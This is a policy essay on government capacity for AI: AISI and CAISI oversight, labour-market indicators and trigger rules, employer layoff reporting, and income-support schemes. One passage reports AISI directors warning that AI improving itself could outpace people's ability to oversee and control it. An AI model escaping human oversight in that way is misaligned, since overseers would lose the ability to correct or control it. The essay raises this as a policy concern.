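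Whistleblowers can tell officials things that nobody thought to ask about. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee heard in October from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It put their evidence straight to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned AISI. This is a good way to run a hearing because the companies had to answer at once.

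A public hearing suits people who have already resigned, but someone who still works at an AI company needs a named official to contact in confidence, a law that overrides any confidentiality agreement, and protection from dismissal. The business committee considers Britain's protections insufficient. Better protections would help staff at Google DeepMind in London much more than engineers in California, who mostly depend on American law.

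### The letter of 29 November 2026

On 29 November, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Prime Minister Burnham a letter about AI companies using AI to build their next models. They said there was evidence that this was speeding up development, but that it was "highly uncertain" how far it would go. They believed, again with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also warned that current safety techniques had significant limitations, and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times.

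Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day and published all of it that afternoon. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and principles for an agreement among the G20 countries. The AI Security Institute (AISI) released its *Technical primer* alongside the letter. The *Technical primer* covers what developers could do and what evidence would help governments follow the automation of AI research.

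The letter did not cause everything that Burnham announced. He had already spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday. The £500 million came from the Budget, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. It also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so AISI may get only a small part of it. The cabinet committee is new, and with Burnham as chair it could settle disputes that Narayan can't settle alone. Its value will depend on how often it meets and whether departments have to carry out its decisions.

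Publishing the letter also lets anyone check what the experts wrote, including how uncertain they were. After reading out the first passage, Burnham added in his own words that AI improving itself without people seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months", and The Straits Times attributed that phrase to the letter. Directors who expect to see their advice in the newspapers may write more cautiously, but they can put sensitive details in a classified annex.

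It is hard to tell whether AISI's move to the centre of government made the letter possible, because the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was already advising Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, on AI in May. A personal link like that works well, but it is less durable than a director's right to write to the prime minister because it can disappear when the prime minister or the adviser leaves.

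### The United States

The US counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI will receive about $10 million this year, according to The New York Times. Even if AISI's £360 million total were spread over five years, it would come to nearly ten times as much per year.

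Unlike AISI, CAISI belongs to a government with power over the AI companies. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give federal officials access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to pre-release reviews.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that "voluntary" review of AI models is licensing in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that has seen this happen to a rival will find it hard to refuse a review.

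This arrangement is no better than licensing, even though a company may still legally release a model without anyone's approval and export controls are a clumsy tool that officials won't want to use often. A proper licence would come with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, but as of early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

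The officials with power are also separate from those who test models. The September request to withhold models from Britain came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, not from CAISI. Companies may tell testers more if the testers are not also enforcers. But CAISI, with $10 million, may struggle to check many frontier models within 30 days, and the officials who decide could easily act without its advice.

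### What Congress lost in 1995

Legislatures need their own experts too, because otherwise they must rely on the executive branch to assess its own claims. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 for this reason. A board of six Republicans and six Democrats oversaw the office, which produced about 750 studies. In 1988, for example, it warned that the software for President Reagan's proposed missile shield might fail catastrophically when first used in a war. Members of Congress could therefore check the Pentagon's claims against analysis by people who did not report to it.

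A new Republican majority stopped the office's funding in 1995, saving about $22 million a year. Critics complained that its studies took too long, often well over a year, and that other agencies could do the work. Slow studies would be a bigger problem for AI, where a study can go out of date in months, but Congress could have asked for shorter ones. By closing the office, Congress lost staff who remembered earlier technologies and a place where both parties together chose what to study. Since 2019, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has built up a technology team that does part of the same job. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive it by funding it again.

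Britain's Parliament has its own research staff. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, introduced MPs to the subject the day before the October hearing. But only AISI has tested the models, and it works for the prime minister. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that MPs asked to meet the institute in July and got no confirmation until September. MPs would depend less on invitations from AISI if Parliament employed a few technical specialists with clearance to read the institute's unpublished results.

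### Officials' own use of AI

AI can also help a small staff do more. Narayan announced in October that two British pilot projects had used frontier models to search government systems and found more than 1,000 possible weak spots. Officials then have to confirm each one, work out which services it affects and install a fix. The models may find problems faster than departments can fix them.

The evidence from office work is mixed. In 2025 the Government Digital Service reported that 20,000 civil servants who tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant thought it saved them 26 minutes a day on average. A smaller pilot at the business department found no robust evidence that time savings had made staff more productive. Both trials used tools from 2024, and today's agents can do far more. Even so, a department should measure whether it answers letters or finishes inspections sooner, because people are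 poor at estimating how long their own work takes.

An office that oversees AI companies shouldn't rely on a company's model to summarise that company's safety evidence, or put classified material into a system that outsiders run. It can have another company's model check the first one's work, and use a downloadable model on government machines for classified files. Staff also need to do some analysis by hand so that they can still work if an attack takes the tools offline.

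### How expert offices fail

Industry can capture a government office without bribery. Officials who need access from AI companies may soften their findings, and those who hope to work at one may avoid antagonizing it. AISI has found gaps in every model it has tested, which suggests that industry hasn't captured its testing so far, but this is harder to judge because AISI keeps much of its research private.

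Moves from government to industry are easier to see. In September the chair of the Commons science committee raised concerns about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. UK Parliament published a letter setting out the complaint. A paid waiting period before former officials may lobby would reduce the problem, but it would also make some recruits hesitate to join.

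Short terms attract good people, but they soon leave. AISI had an interim director in May, and Henry de Zoete had taken over by September. If only one person knows how a test works or whom to call at each company, the office loses that knowledge when they leave. Offices can require staff to write down their methods, stagger contracts and have two people in touch with each company. They should also keep some permanent staff who know how to get a decision through Whitehall.

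A country can appoint an AI minister, a taskforce chair and a cabinet committee and still have nobody with the legal authority to order a cloud company to shut down a model. AISI does not have that authority.

Reorganisation causes trouble even when the new arrangement is better. The institute's name changed from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025, and Burnham moved it to a different part of government in July 2026. At the end of November 2026, its website still described it as part of its old department. The outdated website matters little, but staff may also need new contracts, budgets, computer accounts and agreements for sharing secrets. MPs waited two months for a meeting around the time of the move, though the move may not have caused the delay. A prime minister who moves such an office can limit the disruption by keeping its director, budget and computer systems in place for the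 first year, and by making one person responsible for answering AI companies' calls throughout the move.

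## Tracking social change and setting triggers for action

Expert officials can test a frontier model in days or weeks, but measuring AI's effects on a country takes longer because the evidence comes from employers, schools and tax offices, and some of it appears only every few years. A government needs early figures on what AI can do, how widely people use it, and what is happening to jobs, wages, the hiring of young workers, tax receipts, schooling and trust. When Gandhi and colleagues tested their resilience indicators on Australia, they often struggled to find up-to-date information.

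### Where the figures come from, and what they miss

Official surveys are the usual starting point for tracking jobs. In the United States, the Current Population Survey asks households every month who is working. It covers the self-employed and people who have never had a job, but its sample is too small to follow 23-year-old programmers from month to month. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the Census Bureau builds mainly from employers' records, give much more detail on ages and industries but arrive late. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) used a release from the third quarter of 2026, and its data stopped at the end of 2025.

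Payroll records show changes in hiring sooner. ADP handles payroll for firms with over 26 million American workers, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a monthly dashboard based on ADP's records. The dashboard sorts workers by age and by how *exposed* their occupation is, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up. The study behind it, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, which leaves out start-ups and firms that closed. The sample also overrepresents large employers, and about 30% of job titles were missing before the researchers filled in what they could.

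Unemployment benefit claims are another quick source of data. California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) sorts new claims by how exposed each person's last job was to AI. It misses the self-employed and young people who haven't earned enough to qualify, such as graduates who can't find a first job.

AI companies know what people use their products for. Anthropic's Economic Index matches requests to its Claude models with the tasks of each occupation, and separates requests that replace a worker's effort from those that assist it. Surveys can't easily provide this detail. But the index covers only Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic decides what to publish. The Stanford study and the California tracker both use the index, so a change in Anthropic's policy could damage both public indicators. A government could instead require comparable figures from every large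 AI company and have its statistics office combine them.

Exposure ratings also go out of date. The most common ones estimate what language models of GPT-4's generation could do, and today's agents can do far more.

The best international sources on schooling and trust come from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Its PISA tests measure what 15-year-olds know, and its trust survey asks people how far they trust public institutions. Tax data are available much sooner, since the US Treasury reports the tax withheld from wages every working day. But that figure can hide job losses if top earners' pay is rising.

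| What to watch | Best current source | How often | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | METR's tests of how long a task AI can finish | When new models appear | Often weeks |
| Use of AI | Anthropic's Economic Index | Every few months | A month or two |
| Jobs | Current Population Survey | Monthly | About a week |
| Layoffs in exposed jobs | California's tracker | Monthly | Two to three weeks |
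| Hiring of young workers | ADP payroll records | Monthly | Up to two months |
| Wages of new hires | Quarterly Workforce Indicators | Quarterly | About nine months |
| Tax receipts | US Treasury's daily statement | Daily | One working day |
| Schooling | PISA | Every three or four years | About a year |
| Trust | OECD trust survey | About every two years | Most of a year |

IFP, an American think tank, reported in August 2026 that the length of the software tasks AI can finish was doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, that length would grow more than a hundredfold in the four years between two PISA tests. An education ministry that wants earlier warning could give a short handwritten test to a few thousand randomly chosen pupils every term.

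### What the employment studies found

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the others. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth still grew by about 4%.

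Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, similarly found that unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022 because people there take longer to find a new job, not because they lose jobs faster.

In a version of the Stanford analysis that compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed, the gap for young workers halves from about 18 percentage points to about 9 once Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for how many people in each occupation have degrees. Something other than AI might be hurting graduates. But AI might also affect the kind of work graduates do, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate.

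The Danish study *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) offers the best evidence against AI as the cause. It surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. It then compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after chatbots arrived. The average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the study rules out average effects larger than 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations did fall in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others.

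That is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which firms buy AI and stop hiring juniors. But the Danish records end in December 2024, before capable AI agents were available, and an employer might also stop hiring because it expects AI to improve. In the United States, by contrast, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment inside firms that adopted AI, mainly through slower hiring.

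Similar falls in young people's employment after earlier recessions are a further reason for caution. Meng and Chen compared workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, in exposed industries and in others. By the end of 2025, young people's employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16% relative to the other groups. The same calculation gives falls of about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008 recession, neither of which involved chatbots. However, older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, whereas this time they seem not to have.

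Studies of total unemployment find much less. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in June to August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market, compared with the previous four summers. This held even when counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking. The comparison would only partly capture a gradual rise since 2022. In California, unemployment claims from AI-exposed occupations have not surged statewide, but they have risen and stayed high among graduates and in the San Francisco Bay Area.

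*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) cites a larger estimate from a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US: the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. The report's researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap.

AI has not caused mass unemployment so far, but it is probably making it harder for some young people to start a career, though nobody has shown how much of that difficulty is due to AI. A government that tracks only layoffs will miss this effect.

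### Productivity and labour's share of income

National accounts don't resolve the question. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That is below the 3.2% annual growth that the 1960s automation commission considered manageable. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

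Productivity can rise even if nobody uses AI. If firms stop hiring beginners, who produce less than experienced staff, average output per hour goes up. AI can also change work while productivity stays flat, because staff spend the time they save on training, checking and reorganising. Humlum and Vestergaard saw a good deal of this in Denmark.

The fall in labour's share of income could mean that AI is moving income from workers to owners, but there are several other possible explanations. Gross domestic income includes rent, profits and the depreciation of equipment, so labour's share can fall as expensive data-centre chips wear out. Firms with little competition can also raise their margins without AI, and economists were debating labour's falling share long before ChatGPT. To identify AI's part, a statistics office would need to know which firms adopted it and when.

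### How to build a trigger

California has a useful indicator of AI-related job loss, but no action is tied to it. Route Fifty's *California has started to track AI-related job loss* (2026) quotes Ben Hyman, who helped build the tracker, calling its findings "an early signal, not a call for any particular policy response". That caution is proper for a researcher, but a government also has to decide at what figure it will act, and this is easier to agree on before anyone knows who will have to pay. Amodei worries that governments' early steps are already at least a year behind AI.

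A trigger has five parts:

- an indicator, such as the unemployment rate
- a threshold
- an averaging period, so that one odd month doesn't set it off
- an action, with money and legal authority already in place
- a rule about who may override it

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed the best-known example in 2019, as a way to start payments to households early in a recession. Let *A* be the average unemployment rate over the latest three months. The Sahm rule is met when

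*A* − (lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months) ≥ 0.5 percentage points

The rule measures a change, so it works whether a country's normal unemployment rate is 4% or 8%. It can still give a false alarm, as it did in July 2024, when American unemployment met the rule and no recession followed.

Some triggers use a fixed level instead. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would let unemployment benefits last 52 weeks, up from the usual 26, once unemployment reached 8.5%. In the recession that began in December 2007, unemployment did not pass that level until March 2009. Someone laid off at the start would have used up 26 weeks of benefits in the summer of 2008, and Congress had to pass an emergency extension.

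A trigger can also depend on what AI can do. IFP wants thresholds for automated AI research. Once AI reached one, companies would have incentives to move staff and computing power from the riskiest work to safety or practical applications. People who disagree about whether AI will ever reach such a threshold may still agree on what to do if it does. Winter and Bullock's plan to keep options open had no such condition.

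Small details can decide whether a trigger fires. For September 2026, the California tracker reported a modest seasonally adjusted increase in claims from exposed occupations, while its unadjusted three-month average fell by 4.4% on one measure of exposure and 9.1% on the other. A law that referred only to "claims" would let ministers choose which of these figures to use. The law should also specify what happens if a month's data are missing, since the Current Population Survey did not take place in October 2025, during a government shutdown.

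A minister must be able to stop a trigger that is plainly wrong, but a minister who can do this quietly will be tempted to do it whenever money is short. Under a sensible rule, the independent statistics office would calculate the figure, and the action would start automatically if the figure met the trigger. The minister could then suspend the action but would have to publish reasons, and the suspension would lapse unless parliament confirmed it within, say, 30 days.

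### A false alarm and a late alarm

Suppose a government applies the Sahm rule to people whose last job was in an AI-exposed occupation. In this invented example, the group's lowest three-month average unemployment rate in the past year is 4.0%. In April two insurers close their call centres, and most of the staff find new work by summer.

| | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
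| Monthly rate (%) | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Three-month average (%) | 4.03 | 4.23 | 4.53 | 4.57 | 4.37 | 4.07 |
| Rise over the past year's low (points) | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.07 |

The May figure triggers the alarm, but officials don't publish it until June, when the monthly rate is already back to 4.2%. The government therefore starts an emergency programme after the problem has mostly passed.

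A slow rise creates the opposite problem. Suppose the monthly rate is 4.0% until March of the first year and then rises by 0.1 percentage points every quarter, with a slightly larger jump at the start of the third year.

| | Mar, year 1 | Dec, year 1 | Sep, year 2 | Dec, year 2 | Mar, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month average (%) | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Rise over the past year's low (points) | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

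The rule triggers two years after unemployment began to rise, when the rate is already 0.9 percentage points higher. Without the final jump it would never have triggered, because it uses only data from the past year. This is a serious weakness for tracking the effects of AI, which may change hiring gradually.

The government could usefully add a second test that looks further back, and also act whenever the average is 0.6 points above its lowest level in three years. The slow rise would then trigger action six months earlier, in September of the second year. The call-centre closures would not trigger it, because that rise peaked at 0.57. It is easy to fit a rule to two invented episodes, so a ministry should test its own rule on decades of real data. It could also set a lower threshold of 0.3 at which officials would only get ready to act. In this example, that threshold would have been met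 by December of the first year.

An indicator based on people's last occupation leaves out graduates who can't find a first job, and the evidence of harm is strongest for this group. Changing the threshold wouldn't fix this, so a better trigger would add the rate at which firms hire people under 26.

Even a good trigger can be set off by an ordinary recession instead of AI, as the earlier downturns show. That hardly matters for income support, since people out of work need money whatever the cause. But when the planned action is aimed at AI itself, such as a special tax on AI companies, the trigger should first start an inquiry into whether AI is responsible.

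### Asking employers

Some legislators want employers to say when AI is the reason for a layoff. New York began asking about this on its official layoff notices in 2025, and no notice cited AI over the next year (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Yet Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new work, counted 142,393 American job cuts attributed to AI so far in 2026, or 21% of all cuts.

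Employers have reasons to tell investors and governments different things about why they cut jobs. An executive who tells investors that AI made 500 jobs unnecessary sounds modern, and better than one who admits to overhiring. Saying the same on a government form risks conflict with unions and perhaps a future tax. The Challenger figure may therefore be too high, and New York's zero is almost certainly too low.

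Even an honest employer may not know whether AI caused its job cuts. Suppose a bank gives its analysts an AI tool, loses a large client and cuts 60 jobs. It could reasonably attribute the cuts to the tool, the loss of the client or both.

California's legislators repeatedly changed which job losses SB 951 would require employers to report. An early draft covered jobs eliminated "in whole or primarily" by AI or other automation, according to the law firm Ogletree. By June the wording was "in whole" (Reuters, 2026), which would have let employers avoid reporting by naming any second cause. The final text, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, says "in whole or in substantial part" (GovBuddy, *SB 951*, 2026). Employers will have to list the jobs affected, the functions they are automating and the type of AI, and the state will publish a summary every quarter. An official estimate for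 an earlier draft put the cost at $1.8 million to set up and at least $400,000 a year after that (California Legislature, *SB 951*, 2026), which is very little for a new national model.

The law's limited coverage is a bigger problem than its wording. It covers layoffs of 50 or more people within 30 days at sites with at least 75 staff, so an employer can stay below the limit by cutting 40 jobs a month. An employer that stops hiring junior staff doesn't have to report anything. State officials must study such hiring freezes by January 2028, but the law doesn't require them to recommend that employers report the freezes.

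Connecticut has asked employers about AI in layoff notices since October. A bipartisan bill in Congress would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. The EU's 1998 directive on collective redundancies already makes employers tell the authorities why they are planning large layoffs, and Britain's redundancy form has long listed new technology among the possible reasons. These older requirements also have the weakness of relying on the employer's own explanation.

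New York's legislature tried a broader approach in June, passing a bill that would require firms with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In late August its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it. Annual reports are too slow to set off a trigger, but they could cover jobs that firms never advertise. They would be more reliable if firms had to report facts an inspector can check, such as how many people under 26 they hired in each occupation and which AI systems they paid for. Statisticians could then look for AI's effect across thousands of firms without relying on firms to say whether AI had changed their hiring.

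## Preparing work, incomes and education

When a trigger is met, the government needs a programme that is ready to start. The right programme depends on how many people AI has displaced, how quickly, and whether they can find other jobs. Anthropic (2026) sorts its proposals for the United States by three levels of unemployment: about 5%, with people changing jobs unusually often; about 10%; and higher than any past peak. Anthropic sells technology that may displace people, and taxpayers would fund most of the early measures it proposes, but the ordering is useful because a measure that helps at one level, such as a subsidy for existing jobs, can do harm at another.

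The table gives rough estimates of how long the main measures take to start.

| Displacement | Measure | If prepared | If unprepared | What to build now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Short training courses | Months | One to two years | Agreements with colleges and employers |
| Slow | Wage insurance | Weeks | A year or more | Draft law; tax records linked to benefit claims |
| Fast, in some occupations | Longer unemployment benefit | Days | Months | Claims software that staff can change quickly |
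| Fast, in some occupations | Short-time work | Weeks | Months | Draft law; up-to-date payroll data |
| Lasting | Basic income | Weeks | A year or more | A checked list of residents and bank accounts |

Everything in the last column costs far less than the payments themselves, and most of it would also help in an ordinary recession.

### Slow displacement

Losing a job is expensive even when other jobs are available. People who lose a job they have held for a long time typically earn 15 to 25% less each year for the rest of their working lives, a total loss of about $220,000, according to The Hamilton Project (2023). They lose less if they find similar work, and much more if they have to change industry or occupation, as many people displaced by AI would.

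Whole regions can also take a long time to recover. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American local labour markets that faced heavy competition from Chinese imports with others that faced less. The surge in imports levelled off around 2010, but employment rates and incomes in the hardest-hit places were still depressed in 2019. AI mostly threatens office jobs, many of them in large cities with plenty of other employers. The damage may therefore be less concentrated, although those employers could be cutting the same jobs.

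Retraining is the traditional remedy, and the evidence for it is mixed. The American Trade Adjustment Assistance programme gave long training courses and extended unemployment benefit to people who lost their jobs to foreign trade. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants with similar people outside the programme. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that wanted Congress to end the programme, counts this study in its *Trade Adjustment Assistance* as the fourth evaluation to find the programme ineffective at improving employment.

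*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* found a more favourable result using a better comparison. Some officials approved applications more readily than others, and chance largely determined which official handled a case, so the study could compare similar people who differed mainly in which official they got. Among 300,000 workers, those whose applications succeeded earned $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly gain had faded by the end. The earlier method is more open to error because people who choose two years of training may already have had worse prospects.

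The best evidence on retraining workers exposed to AI comes from *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, by Hyman, Lahey and colleagues. They examined 1.9 million periods of government-funded training between 2012 and 2024, and compared trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. For people from highly exposed occupations, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of that came from moving into less exposed occupations, and less from learning skills that complement AI.

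That is encouraging, but employers were short of staff for much of 2022–2024, and the people who chose training may have been more determined than those who didn't. It is also uncertain which occupations will stay less exposed. Someone who starts a two-year bookkeeping course may find that AI agents do most bookkeeping by the time they finish. Courses that last a few months and lead to a particular employer's vacancies are safer, and Anthropic cites evidence that such courses have raised incomes significantly. A ministry could revise the list of courses it funds every year, using hiring data, and pay colleges partly according to how many trainees still have jobs a year later.

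Licensing reform is cheaper still. Roughly 24% of American workers hold a licence or certificate. Anthropic proposes paying states to recognise each other's licences or shorten the route to qualifying. Mutual recognition would let an electrician move to another state without qualifying again, though a displaced accountant would still need training to become an electrician.

*Wage insurance* pays people part of the difference when a new job pays less than their old one. Someone whose salary falls from £40,000 to £30,000 might receive half the difference, £5,000 a year, for two years. Unlike unemployment benefit, wage insurance starts when people find work, so it encourages them to accept a job sooner.

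The American trade programme offered wage insurance on roughly these terms to people aged 50 or over, without requiring training. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) used records of 76,500 displaced workers to compare those just above the minimum age with those just below it. The rules for disability benefit also relax at 50, which discourages work, so they removed that effect by subtracting the difference at age 50 among workers whose firms had been refused trade assistance.

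People eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be in work during the first two years. This effect disappeared after four years, but by then they had earned over $18,000 more in total than people slightly too young to qualify, who had earned about $69,000 on average. Under conservative assumptions, the scheme more than paid for itself through extra tax and lower spending on unemployment benefit. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) found that, in Virginia, wage insurance and the trade programme's training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

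Canadian and German schemes did less well, perhaps because of their rules. Canada required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, but over 40% of the eligible Americans who found work took longer than that. Germany made people apply before they started the new job, and few did. A government copying the idea should avoid both rules, and could have the tax office send the payment automatically when someone's recorded pay falls after a layoff.

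The American result may not hold if AI displaces millions of people. Wage insurance helped mainly by getting people back to work faster, and if everyone had it, they would compete for the same vacancies. Eligible workers were no more likely than others to change industry, so the scheme may not move people out of occupations that AI is shrinking. It also offers nothing to graduates who have never had a job.

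The United States has less capacity for this than it used to, because the trade programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in July 2022. The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, has proposed extending the programme to workers who lose their jobs to technology, using an official list of affected occupations. The list would avoid relying on each employer's explanation for a layoff, but helping everyone who permanently loses a job, whatever the cause, would be simpler.

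### Fast displacement in some occupations

If an occupation shrinks within a year or two, retraining will come too late for many of its workers, so income support has to come first. Extending unemployment benefits is the quickest option, because the offices, staff and rules already exist. Critics object that longer benefits discourage people from looking for work. Anthropic cites research finding that extensions had little such effect in the recession that began in 2007 or in the pandemic, and that they helped families keep up essential spending. Most of the jobs came back in both cases. If AI has eliminated the jobs, longer benefits only postpone the fall in spending, although they give people more time to find other work.

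Old computer systems can hinder a government as much as old laws. In 2020 Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, partly because many states' systems could not calculate a percentage of each person's wage, so most recipients got more than they had earned at work. Many states also took months to carry out emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. A state can replace its software before a crisis and test it with a simulated surge in claims, such as ten times the normal number in a week.

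*Short-time work* schemes support people before they lose their jobs. In Germany's version, an employer with too little work cuts hours instead of staff, and the state replaces about 60% of the lost take-home pay. Britain's pandemic furlough scheme paid 80% of wages, up to £2,500 a month, for people doing no work. It opened for claims a month after the chancellor announced it, because the tax office already had recent payroll records for nearly every employee. The self-employed waited longer for their scheme, and many who had started recently got nothing from it at first because they had not yet filed a tax return. Better records on freelancers would therefore help governments prepare for AI, which can already do a good deal of freelance writing, design and programming.

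Britain's furlough scheme cost about £70 billion over eighteen months. The expense was easier to defend in a pandemic because most restaurants and shops would want their staff back when it ended, whereas an insurer that has replaced its claims handlers with AI won't want to rehire them. Anthropic acknowledges that job subsidies can prop up unproductive firms, and proposes tax credits for companies that move people into substantially different roles when they adopt AI. The credits would suit a bank that retrains its clerks to investigate fraud, but they would also tempt firms to rename jobs or claim for moves they would have made anyway. Anthropic names fraud as a problem to solve.

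If unemployment reached around 10%, Anthropic would also support rules and incentives to control how fast firms displace workers. These would apply equally to every firm, because one that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals. Economists have made a similar argument for taxing technologies that replace labour while other ways of compensating people are costly. However, officials would have to decide whether a new system replaces staff or helps them, and the earlier attempts to define AI-related layoffs show how hard that is. A slower rollout would also delay benefits such as cheaper legal advice or faster diagnosis.

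### What it costs to replace half of lost wages

Suppose a country has 30 million workers, each earning £35,000 a year, and AI leaves 3% of them without work. The government pays those workers half their lost earnings.

- People affected: 3% × 30 million = 900,000
- Payment to each: £35,000 / 2 = £17,500 a year
- Total: 900,000 × £17,500 = £15.75 billion a year

If those 900,000 people instead found jobs paying 20% less, each would lose £7,000. Half of that is £3,500, so the total would fall to £3.15 billion, a fifth as much. A programme that gets people back to work quickly can therefore save far more than it costs, provided the jobs exist.

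Britain's workforce is roughly this size. In October its AI minister promised that the government would "never leave working people to bear the cost of this change" (Narayan, 2026, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*), but he did not commit to a payment, programme or budget. The £15.75 billion in the example is more than thirty times the £500 million the latest Budget set aside for AI testing and cyber defences, but it is still affordable, at less than a quarter of what the furlough scheme cost.

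A scheme based on lost wages would miss people who have never worked. Anthropic proposes a monthly payment for those who have never worked and have searched for a job for some time, and for people whose unemployment benefit has run out. The payment would be higher for those who take jobs in fields short of staff, such as care and teaching. Any such scheme needs a record of young people who are looking for work but don't qualify for benefits, and a government can start building one now by letting them register.

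### A lasting fall in the demand for labour

Temporary support assumes that people will eventually find work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models when that assumption fails. In the model, production requires equipment and thinking, and either people or AI can do the thinking. As long as some essential tasks need people, human work remains scarce and workers keep a large share of income in the long run, however good AI gets at everything else. But if AI can do all the essential tasks, equipment such as chips and robots becomes the scarce ingredient, and its owners' share of income approaches 100%.

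The model leaves out much of the economy, including how much people would pay for a human nurse or musician when a machine was cheaper. But it does show why 90% automation could be very different from 100%, and why ownership would matter so much. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, American income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth scores 0.75, and ownership of publicly traded shares scores above 0.9.

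*Universal basic income*, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions, is the best-known response. No country has adopted one permanently, but researchers have run many trials of *guaranteed income*, which usually goes to a limited group. In the most informative American trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 to receive $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40, lived in Texas or Illinois, and had an average household income of about $29,900, so the larger payment raised it by about 40%.

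*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work. Their own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners also worked less, and each dollar of payment reduced the household's other income by about 28 cents. Recipients used the time mostly for leisure. They did not find better jobs, and degree completion did not increase significantly. Their wellbeing improved in the first year and then returned to the comparison group's level.

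OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had often said that AI might make a basic income necessary. Research grants, including public ones, paid for the study's design and analysis, and the results were not especially favorable to basic income, which is some reassurance about the study's independence.

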